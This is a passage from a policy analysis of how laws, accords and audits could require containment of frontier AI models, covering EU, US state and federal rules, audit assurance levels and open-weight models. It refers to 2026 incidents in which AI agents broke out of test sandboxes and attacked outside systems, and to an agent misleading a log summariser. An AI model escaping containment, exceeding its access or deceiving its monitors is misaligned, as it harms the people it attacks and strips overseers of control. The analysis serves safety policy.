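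| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much as in California | None beyond the developer's own framework |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | A bill, under revision | Yes | Security for weights, but nothing on sandboxes |
| White House accord | Signed in September 2026; voluntary | Yes | A general aim, with no test |

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model belongs in this category if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. They must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

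The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but the risks a developer must assess include those that arise from development. A company that plans to sell a model in Europe therefore has good reason to apply the rules during training. The Act may impose no obligations on a company that keeps a model for its own research.

Signatories to the Code of Practice promise to guard against models that copy themselves to outside systems or commit sabotage, and the measures it lists include virtual machines and isolation for code that a model runs. These commitments are closer to a containment requirement than anything in the American laws. An inspector could confirm that a sandbox exists, but there is no agreed standard for how strong it must be. A harmonised standard could set that level, and would carry the presumption of conformity, which the Code does not.

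SB 53 covers internal use more clearly. It requires a large developer's framework to address catastrophic risk from models the developer uses in-house, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But a loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it probably wasn't reportable as a loss of control.

New York's RAISE Act follows California's law closely and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois adds annual outside audits. These audits could help considerably, but an auditor who checks a company against its own framework will learn about the company's sandbox only if the framework describes it.

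California's other two laws are meant to build a profession of auditors. AB 1405 creates a state registry with standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 requires a state agency to publish criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations". An auditor may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the fee can't depend on the result. SB 813 doesn't require any company to hire an auditor, though it may still become the landmark legislation that Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, called it in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The criteria also concern AI systems "in operation", so they may not suit a model still in training.

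### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and developers that earn and spend more would have heavier duties. The heaviest duties would apply to developers with revenues above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion over three years.

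The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make a large developer publish a framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor each year to check its compliance. The framework would have to cover internal use and the security of unpublished weights. A very large developer would also need a licensed verification organisation to judge whether its precautions were adequate, and that organisation would have access to unredacted records at any time.

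Those provisions do not mention sandboxes or networks. However, a new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for every framework, and those requirements could cite a containment test that CAISSI maintains. Verification organisations would have to show how their methods keep pace with new technology, and would lose their licences if the methods became obsolete, which is the kind of rule a containment test needs.

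The bill's incident clause is broader than California's. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the bill, notes that three of its four triggers require no harm and that developers would have 72 hours to report. One trigger is "loss of control", but the bill's definitions don't include the term, so a company whose agents broke out before anyone tried to stop them could deny that it had lost control. The October definition of a control incident would settle whether such a case counts.

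Some of the bill's other definitions are poorly suited to containment. Precautions are "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could justify an insecure sandbox even when a better one would cost little. Giving a model to a contractor for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it, so sending one to Irregular would not trigger the public report that a release does. The under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, and so could not extend the law to equally dangerous models if developers learn to build them with less computing power.

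The government's power to intervene would be strong but narrow. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day.

"Catastrophic" here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The known break-ins of 2026 did far less harm. Under the bill, a developer that keeps failing to close its network can be fined up to $1 million a day if it has broken its framework, but it can't be ordered to stop. A more useful power for containment would let an official halt one kind of test until an outsider had checked the repair.

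### Would federal law replace the states' rules?

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the bill targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called an earlier draft by the same two representatives the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it harmful overall because it overrode so much state law.

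Trahan has since moved towards that view. Her revised outline of 19 November would let stronger state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but she had not released the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him.

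Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, argued at a panel on 1 December that inconsistent state rules burden small companies most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, responded to the idea of a three-year block on state rules by saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

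A developer can't sensibly run one sandbox for California and another for New York, so the strictest state would in effect set the rule for all of them. Four separate audits of the same network would also waste money. A shared test method would remove most of that waste and still let a state require a higher score. SB 813 already directs the California agency to accept audits prepared for similar requirements elsewhere, where practicable.

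Congress has other bills before it, and any that it doesn't pass by early January will lapse. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but two of the bill's exclusions would apply to that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents in structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others.

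A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, comes closest to addressing containment standards directly. It would require developers to submit their most powerful models for federal testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Legisletter's *S. 2938* reports that the bill would also direct the government to develop "containment protocols". But the duty to take part is tied to release, and the riskiest tests may be over by then.

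Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two more approaches. The Stop Rogue AI Act would have NIST write standards for using agents securely, with several layers of defence. Two other bills would let people sue over hacking by agents. The law firm expects the new Democratic majorities to press for AI legislation, but says its scope and timing are uncertain while a Republican holds the White House.

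### The White House accord

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board.

In the first layer, which bears directly on containment, the companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment and to ensure that the models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The accord therefore covers the right activities, unlike the Kill Switch bill. An executive order in June had concentrated on the period just before release, asking developers for a month's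 access to advanced models, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

The signatories promise an outcome, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. Two companies could hire different auditors, run entirely different checks, and both report success. The signatories plan to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, so they may settle these details themselves. They also accepted that it might later make sense to turn the accord's steps into law.

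### What an inspector would see

A law that requires an audit has to specify how deep the audit goes. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. They rate inspections, not how strongly a company contains its models. The last column below applies the levels to containment.

| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor sees | What this would reveal about containment |
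|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of the model through an interface, a summary of safeguards, written statements by the company | What the model can do, but little about the sandbox |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and testing logs, full safety cases, past incidents, staff in several departments | Whether sampled runs were isolated as planned, and whether staff followed the rules for stopping them |
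| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring | A decision to restart testing, as managers make it |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, inspections at short notice | Hidden copies of a model that run without monitoring |

They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as an early goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they thought only AAL-1 was achievable. They expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year, and thought the upper levels were possible in 2027 if investment began soon.

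The upper levels are designed to catch companies that lie, but in the best-documented incidents of 2026 the bigger problem was that companies were mistaken. Anthropic, for example, would have told an auditor in good faith that its test environments were closed to the internet. An auditor working at AAL-1, where auditors largely accept a company's statements, would probably have repeated the mistake in the report.

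Yet an auditor could have found the open connection by trying it, without months of work or access to the model's internals. A containment inspection could therefore be shallow in most respects and still include a direct test of the boundary. The AAL-1 description doesn't include such a test, so an agency that required only "an AAL-1 audit" might pay for several weeks of questions to the model without the auditor ever examining the network.

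Sampling is a harder problem. Brundage and colleagues warn of "abstraction errors", in which an auditor examines one part and draws conclusions about the whole. Where many researchers build their own environments, an auditor who finds ten sandboxes secure learns little about the eleventh. The auditor could partly address this by testing the shared gateway and the process that creates new sandboxes, and by giving no notice of which sandboxes it will inspect.

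Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when these no longer hold.

The proposal's many authors include people with an interest in it, such as staff of AVERI, which campaigns for audits, and of organisations that test models or insure AI. They may still be right, and the price is modest compared with the damage from a failure. The money for two days of OpenAI's review of past incidents, at $500,000 a day, would cover an AAL-2 audit at the lower estimate.

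Who pays an auditor matters more than how much. An auditor that depends on one developer for its income will hesitate to fail it, and the United States has so few frontier developers that losing one customer means losing a large part of the market. Brundage and colleagues would require payment from another source at AAL-3. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, like the one the United States has for auditors of company accounts.

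### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, outsiders who work within the developer. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

An embedded outside evaluator can notice what an annual audit would miss. When OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July, such an evaluator could have asked who had checked the rest of the package service, weeks before the outside investigators arrived.

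Being on site gives an evaluator no authority, however, and people who share an office with a team may come to see its deadlines as their own. At a minimum, evaluators would need the right to publish a bad result without the company's approval, and someone outside the company to alert in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act would provide such a contact by requiring a verification organisation that found an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

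Inspections also add risk. To judge a sandbox, inspectors need network maps, logs and sometimes the model itself, and every account they receive is another channel. Several of the 2026 break-ins happened at an outside tester. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having AI summarise records that are too sensitive to share. AI summaries are riskier for containment, because the agent under investigation wrote some of the text in the logs and might mislead the summariser.

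A containment standard should also apply to its own inspectors. Their accounts could be read-only where possible, expire after the visit, and appear in the operator's list of permissions. California has taken a first step by requiring its agency to consider cybersecurity lapses as one ground for suspending an auditor.

### Developers and copies out of reach

A national law can apply to foreign developers that sell to the country's residents. The EU AI Act, for example, covers anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever they are based. It has much less power over a laboratory abroad that trains a model and keeps it for its own use, even though an agent that escapes from that laboratory could attack a European hospital as easily as a local one.

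Open-weight models pose a different problem. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, remove its refusals and connect it to the internet. That copy runs outside the developer's sandbox, and the developer cannot switch it off.

A containment rule can work only before a model's weights are published. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing the weights could count as a substantial modification, which calls for a new risk disclosure. A standard could go further and treat publication as the permanent removal of containment. The developer would then have to show that the model is safe enough without containment, even after users retrain it. Companies that host open models could still have duties of their own, but someone with a private cluster could ignore those duties.

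The best open models are not far behind the best closed ones. In late September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, with a score of 58. Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Because the index combines many kinds of task, the gap of about 12 points doesn't show how much worse the open model would be at breaking out of a sandbox. It does suggest that containing closed models gives people time to prepare other defences. If open models keep improving, people will eventually be able to run models at home with the abilities that are most closely guarded today, and those defences will have to be ready by then.

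International agreement could narrow the first gap, though perhaps not the second. Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 audits may eventually be needed to verify a deal between the United States and China on baseline safety and security. Each side would have to believe the result even if it expected the other to cheat. That would take inspectors from more than one country, security clearances, and hardware that can prove what it has been running, but much of this technology isn't ready.

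A more limited agreement needs much less trust. In September 2026 the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, along with a wider dialogue. A government warned about an escaped agent can check its own networks, even if it believes nothing else the other side has told it.
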